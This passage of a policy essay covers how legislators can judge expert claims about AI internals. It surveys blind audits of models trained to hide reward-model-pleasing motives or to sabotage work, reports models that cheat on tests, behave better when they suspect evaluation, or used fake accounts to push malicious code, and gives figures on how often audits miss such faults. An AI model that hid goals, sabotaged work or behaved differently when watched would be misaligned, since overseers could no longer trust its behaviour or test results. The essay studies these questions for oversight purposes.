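The breakdown by party complicates her reading. In the Harvard poll, trust in the CDC fell from 92 to 34 percent among Democrats and from 77 to 47 percent among independents, but rose slightly among Republicans, from 63 to 67 percent. If everyone had been responding to the quality of the committee, Republican trust should have fallen too. Levy's account fits this pattern better, since people seem to have judged the new committee partly by whether they already trusted the politicians who chose it. The drop among independents is some evidence for Jamieson,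 because they had less reason to follow either party. The Annenberg poll also found that 67 percent of adults had confidence in the career scientists at federal health agencies but only 43 percent in the agencies' leaders, so many people distinguished between the two.

### When official bodies disagree

A parent or a state official still had to decide what to do, and could start by finding out how far the two bodies disagreed. On hepatitis B, the CDC continued to recommend vaccinating newborns whose mothers had the virus or hadn't been tested. The AAP recommended the vaccine for all newborns, so the two bodies agreed when the mother had tested positive.

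Policymakers can also ask what changed since the panel's earlier advice. The committee had recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants since 1991, under presidents of both parties. A reversal prompted by a large new study is evidence about the vaccine, but a reversal after one official has replaced every member may mainly be evidence about the official. Members chosen because they already doubt a vaccine would probably vote against it whether or not it was safe, so by Goldman's rule their votes add almost nothing. Committees appointed by many different secretaries had kept the recommendation over those decades, even if, as Kennedy's supporters could say, those secretaries also chose people who agreed with them.

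A non-expert can also consult bodies that the same official doesn't control, but should be careful about counting them as separate opinions. The 29 states and Washington, D.C., that rejected the federal vaccine guidance don't represent 30 independent judgments. Healthcare Journal of Baton Rouge's *29 States and D.C. Now Reject Federal Vaccine Guidance* points out that every state with a Democratic governor had rejected it, while many Republican states had not. The twelve organisations that endorsed the AAP's schedule may have relied largely on the AAP's own review. Foreign panels are more independent, but their advice may differ for local reasons. Britain and Denmark, for example, give the hepatitis B vaccine at birth only to babies at higher risk, but this doesn't show that the vaccine is unsafe, since the virus is rare in both countries and nearly all pregnant women there are tested for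 it.

Outside bodies can take over only part of a panel's work. At a conference in autumn 2026, a former president of the American College of Physicians called the medical societies' advice "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one", because the societies lacked the resources to replace a working committee. IDSA Reporter also quotes a physician who advised colleagues to check what they read on the CDC's website against other sources. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, praised one outside group, the Vaccine Integrity Project, for publishing how it searched for studies. Few parents will read a search protocol, but other researchers can read it and object publicly if the group has left out inconvenient evidence.

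Governments that set up AI panels can make this kind of conflict less likely by having members' terms end in different years and by splitting appointments among several bodies. A sudden takeover would then be harder, and outsiders would notice one more easily. One official was able to replace the whole vaccine committee because the power to appoint its members belonged to one official. No single government can do that to the IPCC's authors or to the UN's AI panel. The EU's panel depends more heavily on the Commission, which selects its members, and the Safety Report depends on its host government for staff.

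## Asking for tests whose results a non-expert can read

Non-experts who rely on a panel still have to take its word for what the research shows, but they can check some predictions themselves. In Goldman's example, an astronomer predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Anyone there on that day can see whether the sky goes dark. Goldman calls the prediction esoteric before that date, because only experts can judge it, and exoteric afterwards.

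On this view, experts who claim to know what is happening inside a model should use that claim to make a prediction a legislator can check. If a researcher says that a certain pattern of activations makes a model lie, she can predict how much less often the model will lie when she suppresses the pattern, and other people can count the lies.

A claim that a model has a hidden disposition is harder to test than a prediction of an eclipse, because nobody knows when the disposition will appear or whether it exists. Researchers get around this with blind audits, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another group, which doesn't know what the fault is, tries to find it. Because the first group knows the answer, a non-expert can understand whether the second group found the fault, even without following its methods.

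### The audit of March 2025

The best-known blind audit is the one that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The fault they planted involved reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models make mistakes, and a model that knew about them could aim for high scores instead of good answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, explain how Marks's team planted this motive:

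1. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented study from the University of Oxford. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes that include chocolate. Others were not, such as disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. They trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why it was doing so.

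The researchers used the five remaining preferences to check that the planting had worked. The model began to act on preferences it had never practised, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to please reward models, not just 47 separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. The three that could examine its weights and search its training data discovered the motive, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams provoked odd behaviour in conversation, used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious concepts, and searched the training documents, including those about the Oxford study.

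The fourth team's failure is only weak evidence that investigators need to see inside a model. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from its failure which of them mattered.

### Repeating the audit with AI investigators

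A human team can do such an audit only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent investigating the same model found the motive in 13 percent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

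Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in the repeated audits, the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained on data that left them out. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a search tool for incriminating documents. That would be little help if a motive had developed during training without any document describing it.

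Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English, did better on this point. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents using them without access to the training data found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Agents without them succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the method to the reply, and found text that described the chocolate as a known bias of reward models.

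This is real progress, though the method still failed at least 85 percent of the time. Two details also make the result less clear-cut than an eclipse. First, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method just before the midpoint of the model, where earlier work had located activity related to the planted motive. When they applied it further along, the texts mentioned individual preferences but not reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown fault would have no such hint. Second, somebody had to decide what counted as finding the motive. A Claude model graded the agents' reports, and the researchers had widened an earlier grading rule because they thought it gave too little credit to evidence from internals. They may have been right, and they checked the grader against 22 reports they had marked by hand, but the change probably favoured their own method.

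The training data could also be more useful than natural language autoencoders. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, they often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the autoencoders did not help them further.

### Testing many models

One planted fault can't show how well a method works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built models that each had one of 14 faults. One fault was a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers planted each fault using either examples of the behaviour or documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, one more effective than the other. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

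An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each attempt it could submit ten guesses, and the researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. This is generous, because if a real model had only one fault, submitting ten guesses would give its developers at least nine false leads.

When the investigator could only converse with the models, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 percent without looking inside the models. It used a second AI to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of replying as a chatbot. Tools that read or altered activations helped with the easiest group of models, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the more effective training against confession, these tools made the investigator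 slightly less successful.

Looking inside a model helped much more in some cases than the averages suggest. Some models criticised AI regulation whenever a user brought up a specific law. In one version of this test, the investigator found the fault once in 16 attempts by conversation and eight times with a sparse autoencoder, but 15 times with a tool that made the model begin its answers with chosen words. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier audit in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed, so these results don't show that black-box testing is always enough. They did not test natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published three months later.

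A poor result may also come from how the investigator used the tool. Some of the models cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder gave the AI investigator a good clue by showing activity related to competitive programming, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. A human specialist might have used the clue better.

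### Including harmless models

All 56 models had a fault, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless one. An auditor who accused every model would catch every faulty one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind audit at Anthropic that included harmless models. The team trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two versions without this training. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which versions had been trained to sabotage. He could read the reports and transcripts of an automated auditor that had produced about 2,100 test conversations.

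Bowman identified all five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would achieve this once in 32 tries, and picking three at random, knowing that there were three saboteurs, would achieve it once in ten. He put the probability of sabotage above 97 percent for the saboteurs and below 50 percent for the harmless models. The automated auditor's overall scores and summaries alone exposed only one saboteur, because the incriminating conversations involving the other two got lost among thousands of others. Bowman found those conversations by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself.

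The result is encouraging, but three saboteurs are a small sample. A method that caught only 40 percent of saboteurs would still catch all three about 6 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064). Treutlein and colleagues also did not train the saboteurs to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal" was to sabotage Anthropic. The audit examined behaviour, not internals, so it can't support a claim that anyone can read a model's activations.

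### Finding things that aren't there

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis appeared to show brain activity linked to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions separately without correcting for chance results. If each of 1,000 regions has a 5 percent chance of looking significant by accident, about 50 will.

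*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar errors in research on AI. In one demonstration, the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model whose weights were all random. They found activations that seemed to track whether a review was positive, although the model had learned nothing. A standard correction for luck would remove this result, but not every such error. A random network still passes on some information about the words it receives, so a classifier trained on its activations can do better than chance.

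Researchers can test an explanation method by running it on a trained model and on a copy with random weights. If the explanations look equally good, their quality is no evidence that the method has found anything the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check in 2018 for saliency maps, and some of the methods they tested failed it.

Sparse autoencoders have since had trouble with this test too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on several language models and on random versions of them. An AI model then described each pattern the autoencoders found, and the researchers measured how well each description picked out the words that activated the pattern. Descriptions from the random models often scored about as well as those from the trained ones, particularly among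 the larger models.

The patterns in trained models may still be meaningful. In the random models, the patterns tended to respond to one or a few particular words. In the deeper layers of the trained models, they responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract ideas. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores don't measure this difference. A company that reports a high score of this kind should therefore also report the score for a random network.

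Researchers can also randomize part of the tool instead of the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by fixing parts of their autoencoders at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for how well people or machines could interpret their patterns, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether researchers could use the patterns to change specific facts in a model's answers, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

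They also built artificial activations from 3,200 patterns they had chosen, so they knew exactly what an autoencoder should find. In the more realistic version of this test, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the patterns, and the best recovered 43 percent. Yet all four rebuilt the activations fairly well, scoring about 0.71 on the same measure on which natural language autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The two methods are very different, but the experiment shows that a good reconstruction score can't establish that an explanation is true.

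### Changing the supposed cause

If a researcher has correctly identified what causes a behaviour, changing the cause should change the behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6. They asked for a random odd number, but a line of code in the instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the natural language autoencoder's text did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text and altered Claude's activations to match, as they had done to turn the rabbit into a mouse. Claude then gave odd numbers more often.

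The researchers' comparison with a random change is important because almost any disturbance inside a model may alter its answers. Their edit produced more odd numbers than a random change did, which supports the claim that the text had captured something Claude was using. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public service.

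Changing a model's activations can also create misleading evidence. In the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, a tool meant to make models more honest often made them confess to faults they didn't have. The investigator wasted time on false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 percent. A committee that sees a model "admit" to a secret plan in a demonstration should ask whether a harmless model would say the same thing under the same treatment.

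Even when a change to a model has the predicted effect, more than one explanation may fit the result. A large network often contains several routes to the same answer, each of which can produce it alone. Researchers may describe one route correctly and still wrongly predict what the model will do when they block it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this ambiguity as a deeper problem than false positives, and calls passing the comparison with a random network a low bar.

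### Comparing with simpler methods

Some claims about internals are true but not very useful, because an easier method would have given the same result. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to show that their interpretability methods do better than standard alternatives such as rewording the prompt or training the model further. They cite a benchmark on which these two alternatives often controlled a language model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did.

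This comparison matters most to legislators when a company asks for credit for a safety measure or a bill would require one. If talking to a model exposes a fault as reliably as an expensive tool for reading activations, legislators have little reason to require the tool. But the simpler method's success doesn't refute the tool's explanation of the fault. When two very different methods find the same fault, there is more reason to believe both.

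### Three standards for a claim about internals

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could become a form of testing if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable claim is one that a targeted experiment could prove wrong. A reproducible claim holds up when researchers repeat the work or change the conditions slightly. A predictive claim describes what a model will do in situations nobody has tried yet.

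They illustrate the difference with a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and must choose a masculine or feminine form. Suppose that every doctor in its training data is male and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that activates whenever the system chooses the masculine form. The neuron may represent "doctor", in which case the system is guessing gender from a profession, or it may represent "male", in which case it isn't. Both explanations fit all the data, however often researchers repeat the measurement. They make different predictions about a female doctor, so testing the system on a sentence about one would help decide between them.

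Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, and rate none as meeting all three standards. They judge that probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations, are reproducible and may meet the other two standards. They rate sparse autoencoders as not reproducible, partly because the patterns these find depend on the data used to train them. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and several are just "maybe". Lee and one of the colleagues, Barez, also helped to write *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, so the two papers aren't independent calls for stricter standards.

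Prediction is the closest of the three to Goldman's eclipse example and the easiest for a non-expert to judge. The explanation of Claude's Russian answers met this standard reasonably well, though the researchers could have strengthened the case by publishing their prediction before they searched the training data.

### When a model passes

Good results in blind audits may not carry over to faults that arise naturally. Researchers usually plant a fault with a short burst of training on a narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that artificial faults may be unrepresentative. It also acknowledges that it developed and tested its investigating agent on the same model, so the agent could have improved on that model without getting better at audits in general.

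The results may not carry over to the next model either. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models but 22.2 percent on the hardest, even though both groups had the same planted behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like next year's models. Those models may also recognise an audit and behave well during it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done in Anthropic's alignment tests.

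An audit that finds nothing may also be much less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden motive, and that an audit finds such a motive 15 percent of the time and never accuses a harmless model. It will pass all 900 harmless models and 85 of the 100 with a hidden motive. Passing the audit therefore lowers the chance that a model has a hidden motive only from 10 percent to 8.6 percent (85 out of 985). An audit that caught 58 percent would lower it to about 4.5 percent. Auditors who do find a fault may stop there and miss a second one.

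### Six questions to ask

A committee or reporter can put the following questions to anyone who claims to see inside a model. A speaker could rehearse the answers, so it helps to get them in writing and ask a specialist from a rival company or a university to respond.

1. What result would convince you that you are wrong? A good answer describes an experiment and a threshold, preferably before anyone has run it: "If we suppress this pattern and the model deceives users just as often, our explanation is wrong." Someone who can't think of any such result hasn't made a claim that anyone can test.

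2. Has your method found faults that other people planted, and how often did it miss them or accuse a harmless model? The speaker should give numbers and say who knew the answers: "An outside group gave us 40 models, half of them harmless. We caught 13 of the 20 bad ones and wrongly accused two of the others." A company that has tested its method only on faults it planted itself should say so.

3. What does your method report about a network with random weights? A researcher who has checked might say, "The descriptions looked just as readable, so we no longer rely on readability. But on the random network they didn't help us predict anything." It is a bad sign if the speaker has never tried it, unless there is a good reason why the check doesn't apply.

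4. What happened when you changed the supposed cause? The answer should include a comparison: "The model lied in 30 percent of conversations before the change and 5 percent after it. A random change of the same size made no difference." It should also mention whether the model got worse at anything else.

5. Could you have learned this by talking to the model or reading its training data? An honest answer may be yes. A company might reply, "Conversation found the fault in one attempt out of ten and our tool in six, but searching the training data did as well as the tool." Officials would then know that access to the data could be as valuable as the tool.

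6. Which model did you test, and what could you have missed? It is reassuring to hear that the researchers tested the version now in use and that someone else has repeated the result. The speaker should also be willing to say something like, "We looked for deception about shutdown. We didn't look for sabotage, and we would probably miss a fault that appears in one conversation in a million." If the answer is that the model is safe because the scan was clean, the committee should go back to the second question and ask for the miss rate.

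## Deciding without settling who is right

A committee with a miss rate still has to decide whether it is low enough for the model's intended use. Staff can check every letter a model drafts for a legislator, so nobody has to settle whether models are "understood" before using one for this. A company that wants a model to run a power grid unsupervised should have to show much more. On this view, policymakers can usually leave the experts' general dispute open. They need to ask which of the six levels of understanding a particular decision requires and who must show that the model meets it.

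In the US, a lender that turns down an applicant must be able to give specific reasons, so a bank that leaves the decision to a model needs to trace what caused that particular output. A law requiring proof that a model has no dangerous tendency would demand far more. Nobody can yet supply such proof for a large model, so the law would effectively ban large models from the uses it covers. Legislators may want that for some uses, but they should know that the law would have this effect. Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, expects models to become fairly predictable but warns that rules demanding perfect explainability "are unlikely to age well".

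### When the disagreement changes the decision

Suppose an official is deciding whether to approve a use of AI that would bring a benefit of 5, but a hidden fault in the model would cause a loss of 100. One expert puts the chance of the fault at 1 percent and another at 10 percent. If *B* is the benefit, *L* the loss and *p* the chance of the fault, approval is worth *B* − *pL* on average, while refusal is worth 0. Approval is therefore worth 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 4 by the first expert's estimate and 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5 by the second's. The break-even chance is *B*/*L*, or 5 percent, which lies between the two estimates, so the official has to choose between them.

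With a different cost, the official may not have to:

| Cost of the fault | Break-even chance | Value of approval at 1% | Value of approval at 10% | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 4.8 | 3 | Both figures favour approval |
| 100 | 5% | 4 | −5 | The dispute decides |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | −5 | −95 | Both figures favour refusal |

Officials can sometimes change the numbers the decision depends on. If a human check limits the damage to 20, approval is the better choice on either expert's estimate. A clean result from the audit in the earlier example, which caught 58 percent of faults, would lower the second expert's estimate from 10 percent to just below the break-even chance of 5 percent. She could then support approval without changing her mind about how well anyone understands AI.

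The same arithmetic can be used to value further research. An official who thinks each expert equally likely to be right should use the average of their figures, 5.5 percent, and refuse, because approval would be worth −0.5. If a study first established whose figure was right, she would approve in half the cases, gaining 4, and refuse in the other half, for an average gain of 2, so the study would be worth up to 2. If the harm were 20 or 1,000 instead, the study would be worth nothing for this decision, because she would do the same thing whatever it found.

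A standard rule is to choose the option with the highest average value. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, applies it to a skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the skater should try the ice.

Nobody may be able to justify a figure for the chance of a hidden fault. Jeffrey discusses the statistician Abraham Wald's alternative, which is to choose the option with the least bad worst case and needs no such figure. He calls it a counsel of extreme pessimism. In the example it would mean refusing even at a cost of 20, because a fault would leave a net loss of 15. The break-even rule requires less precision than it seems to, since an official only has to judge whether the chance is above or below a threshold. That is still hard when the threshold is 0.5 percent and nobody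 has seen the fault.

### Who decides how much evidence is enough

The costs in the table are people's judgements about how bad a mistake would be, and knowledge of neural networks doesn't supply them. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make such judgements when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide whether it is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how confident the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that an atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

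The argument from inductive risk, in philosophy, explains how two researchers could agree that a model has a 3 percent chance of a hidden fault but disagree about whether it is safe. They disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and a legislator has as much right to an opinion on that as they do.

Jeffrey replied that scientists should state probabilities and leave it to others to accept or reject hypotheses. A batch of polio vaccine might be pure enough for pet monkeys but not for children, and no one can tell from the statement "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" who will receive it. Rudner had anticipated this answer, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 3 percent has accepted the hypothesis that 3 percent is the right figure, and so has decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough.

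Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to the choices scientists make during a study. As *Inductive Risk* explains, she holds that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and set burdens of proof accordingly. In one of her examples, pathologists examined liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Those who examined the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 counted different numbers of tumours. Calling a doubtful spot a tumour rather than harmless favours stricter regulation over the polluter's interests. Researchers who run blind audits make similar choices when they decide what counts as finding the planted fault.

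Jeffrey's advice is more practical for an official, who should ask for a probability instead of a verdict. Douglas's example suggests also asking how much that probability would change if the researchers had made their borderline calls the other way. The official or legislature should then set the threshold. A company receives much of the benefit from its model, while strangers may suffer much of the harm, so when the company announces that the model is "safe enough", it may be using a threshold that those strangers would reject. Rudner thought scientists couldn't avoid making value judgements, and he wanted them to be precise about the ones they make.

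### Who has to provide the evidence

Someone also has to bear the burden of proof, meaning that they lose if the evidence is missing. For medicines, the manufacturer bears it. Since 1962, US law has required companies to show through well-controlled trials that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe. They don't have to show how it works. The Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still don't agree on how it steadies mood.

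Some people want a stricter standard for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London describes the view that accuracy can't justify trust in a medical program unless the program can also justify its recommendations. Doctors who prescribe lithium can't explain how the drug works, but they have good evidence that it helps.

However, drug regulators do more than review trial results. They approve a drug for named conditions and doses, collect reports of side effects, and can withdraw it. Merck took the painkiller Vioxx off the market in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. A drug's formula also stays the same, whereas an AI company may replace its model within months. A government that adopted only trials for AI would leave out many of the precautions that make it reasonable to use a drug nobody fully understands.

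American courts have a procedure for judging experts' methods. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court ruled that federal judges must check whether an expert's reasoning is reliable before a jury hears it. A judge may ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, what standards govern its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. The judge doesn't decide whether the expert's conclusion is true. The side that calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the standard. The federal rules have stated this explicitly since 2023.

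Chief Justice William Rehnquist feared that the Daubert test would turn judges into "amateur scientists", and Levy's doubts about non-experts apply to judges too. But the claim that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem would have been easy to judge under the test, because the letter that made it named no method to examine. Natural language autoencoders would do better, since their developers have published and tested the method, though nobody knows its error rate for faults that arise naturally.

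If one expert says a scan shows that a model is safe and another says it shows that the model is dangerous, a strict judge might exclude both. The outcome would then depend on who has the burden of proof. The company would lose if it had to show that the model was safe, but would win if the government had to show that it was dangerous. Legislators who argue about which expert to believe may therefore be neglecting the more important question of who should bear that burden, on which current bills in the US Congress differ.

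### When good results mislead

The argument so far has assumed that a model's behaviour in tests is a fair guide to its behaviour in use. A well-known medical case shows how this assumption can fail. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center that wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk, so that doctors could treat them outside the hospital. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, and one of these rules alarmed the doctors because it rated patients with asthma as low risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

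The pattern in the data was real. Pneumonia patients with asthma seldom developed severe complications because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. A model that sent them home would have taken away the care that protected them. The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, judged them too risky for real patients, and chose a simpler statistical model.

Further tests on the hospital's records would not have revealed the danger, because in those records the low-risk rating was correct. The team could have found it without looking inside a neural network, by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predictions. The readable rule was useful because it showed them what to check. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, asks what other bad patterns the networks had learned that the rules had missed. A later readable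 model made it easier to look for them, and *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes that model as equal in accuracy to the best of those networks. The model also rated patients with a history of heart disease as lower risk.

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that this later model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare under existing care, while a doctor wants to know what will happen if that care changes. The case supports asking what a decision requires, and shows that accuracy on old records can't replace a trial. A trial that sent patients home would have exposed the fault, but several patients might have died.

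Been Kim, a Google researcher, defends using tools that people only partly understand. In Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, she says she would rather cut down a tree with a chainsaw than a handsaw, even though she doesn't fully understand how the chainsaw works, because she can learn from the manual what to be careful of. But people could write that manual because they knew how chainsaws cause injuries, and nobody has a complete list of the ways a new AI model might fail. Kim's research helps extend that list by letting doctors check, for instance, whether a cancer detector is responding to an irrelevant blue tint in the images.

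Human review can also partly make up for not understanding how a system works. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act autonomously, but not against all unexplained medical AI. For example, a doctor would probably overrule a recommendation to send home a pneumonia patient with asthma.

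### Models that notice the test

Unlike a drug, a language model may notice that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The same figure appears in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

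A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other. Tests can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer.

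*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempted it to cheat. When a line was added saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. The previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick, tentative experiment in a single environment, but a company that used such a benchmark to show that its model was honest would have badly underestimated the cheating.

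Examining internals can help here. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's sense of being tested, it began to misbehave. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, and found them in 43 percent of audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Specialists can also disagree about the cause of an improvement. During an AISI test, the earlier Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training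 or because the models noticed the test.

### When tests of behaviour are enough

The break-even rule helps to show how much this matters if the benefit *B* of 5 and the cost *C* of a failure now apply to each use of a model. Since *n* clean tests rule out only failure rates above roughly 3/*n*, a tester needs about 3*C*/*B* clean tests to get below the break-even rate. That is 12 tests if a failure costs 20, and 600 if it costs 1,000. In the worst case, a model like Mythos 5.2 would behave well whenever it considered that it might be in a test, and only the other 4 percent of tests would be informative. The tester would then need 15,000 tests instead of 600, and no number would be enough if the model recognised every test.

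Those who would judge models by behaviour alone have the better case when tests closely resemble real use, people can notice failures quickly and undo them, and the model has shown no sign of acting differently when it is being tested. Many everyday uses meet these conditions. For example, an office can try a model on last month's letters and stop using it if the drafts are bad.

When a single failure could be catastrophic or irreversible, or when a model may behave well only because it suspects a test, officials have reason to demand evidence from the model's internals, along with a measure of how often the method missed problems in blind audits. If the developer can't provide this, officials can refuse the use or restrict what the model can do until the possible loss is small enough that the available tests are adequate. They don't need to decide whether Amodei or Yudkowsky is right about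 the future of interpretability, but they do need someone independent of the developer to check that the tests were fair and the restrictions work.

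## Whether non-experts can tell better experts from worse

An official who wants an independent check of a developer's tests has to choose who will do it, and will probably go by outward signs such as credentials, interests and track record. Levy doubts that non-experts can do this well, while Anderson thinks most people could. Psychologists and political scientists have tested parts of this question by showing people experts or explanations whose quality the researchers controlled. Most of these studies concern climate, psychology or ordinary web pages, so they apply to AI internals only by analogy.

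### The same scientist with different conclusions

The best-known evidence against relying on outward signs comes from Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*. They surveyed about 1,500 American adults and sorted them by their values. Egalitarian communitarians favour equality and collective responsibility, while hierarchical individualists respect traditional authority and want people to look after themselves. Participants saw a photograph and CV of an invented climate scientist with excellent credentials, and an extract from his book. The researchers chose at random whether the extract called the risks of global warming high or low. Participants then said whether they considered him a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The magazine Pacific Standard, which calls the two groups left and right, reports how many said yes:

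| Group | When he called the risk high | When he called the risk low |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian communitarians (left) | 87% | 47% |
| Hierarchical individualists (right) | 23% | 86% |

The scientist's CV was the same in every case, but the share of people who accepted him as an expert was 40 percentage points lower in one group and 63 lower in the other when his conclusion was unwelcome. People split similarly over guns. When a scientist called concealed firearms highly risky, 80 percent of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, compared with 23 percent of hierarchical individualists, according to The Journalist's Resource.

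Some of this may be reasonable. Suppose a reader is 95 percent sure that the climate risk is high and 80 percent sure that the scientist is a real expert. Suppose also that real experts get such questions right 90 percent of the time and fake ones 50 percent. The reader should then expect a real expert to say "low" with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, and a fake one with probability 0.5. If the scientist says "low", the reader should lower the chance that he is a real expert from 80 percent to 0.8 × 0.14 ÷ (0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 53 percent. If he says "high", the reader should raise it to about 87 percent.

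Few people have first-hand evidence about the climate, so most of those who are 95 percent sure of their view must have got that certainty from others, often from people who share their values. If they then dismiss every scientist who disagrees, no scientist can correct them.

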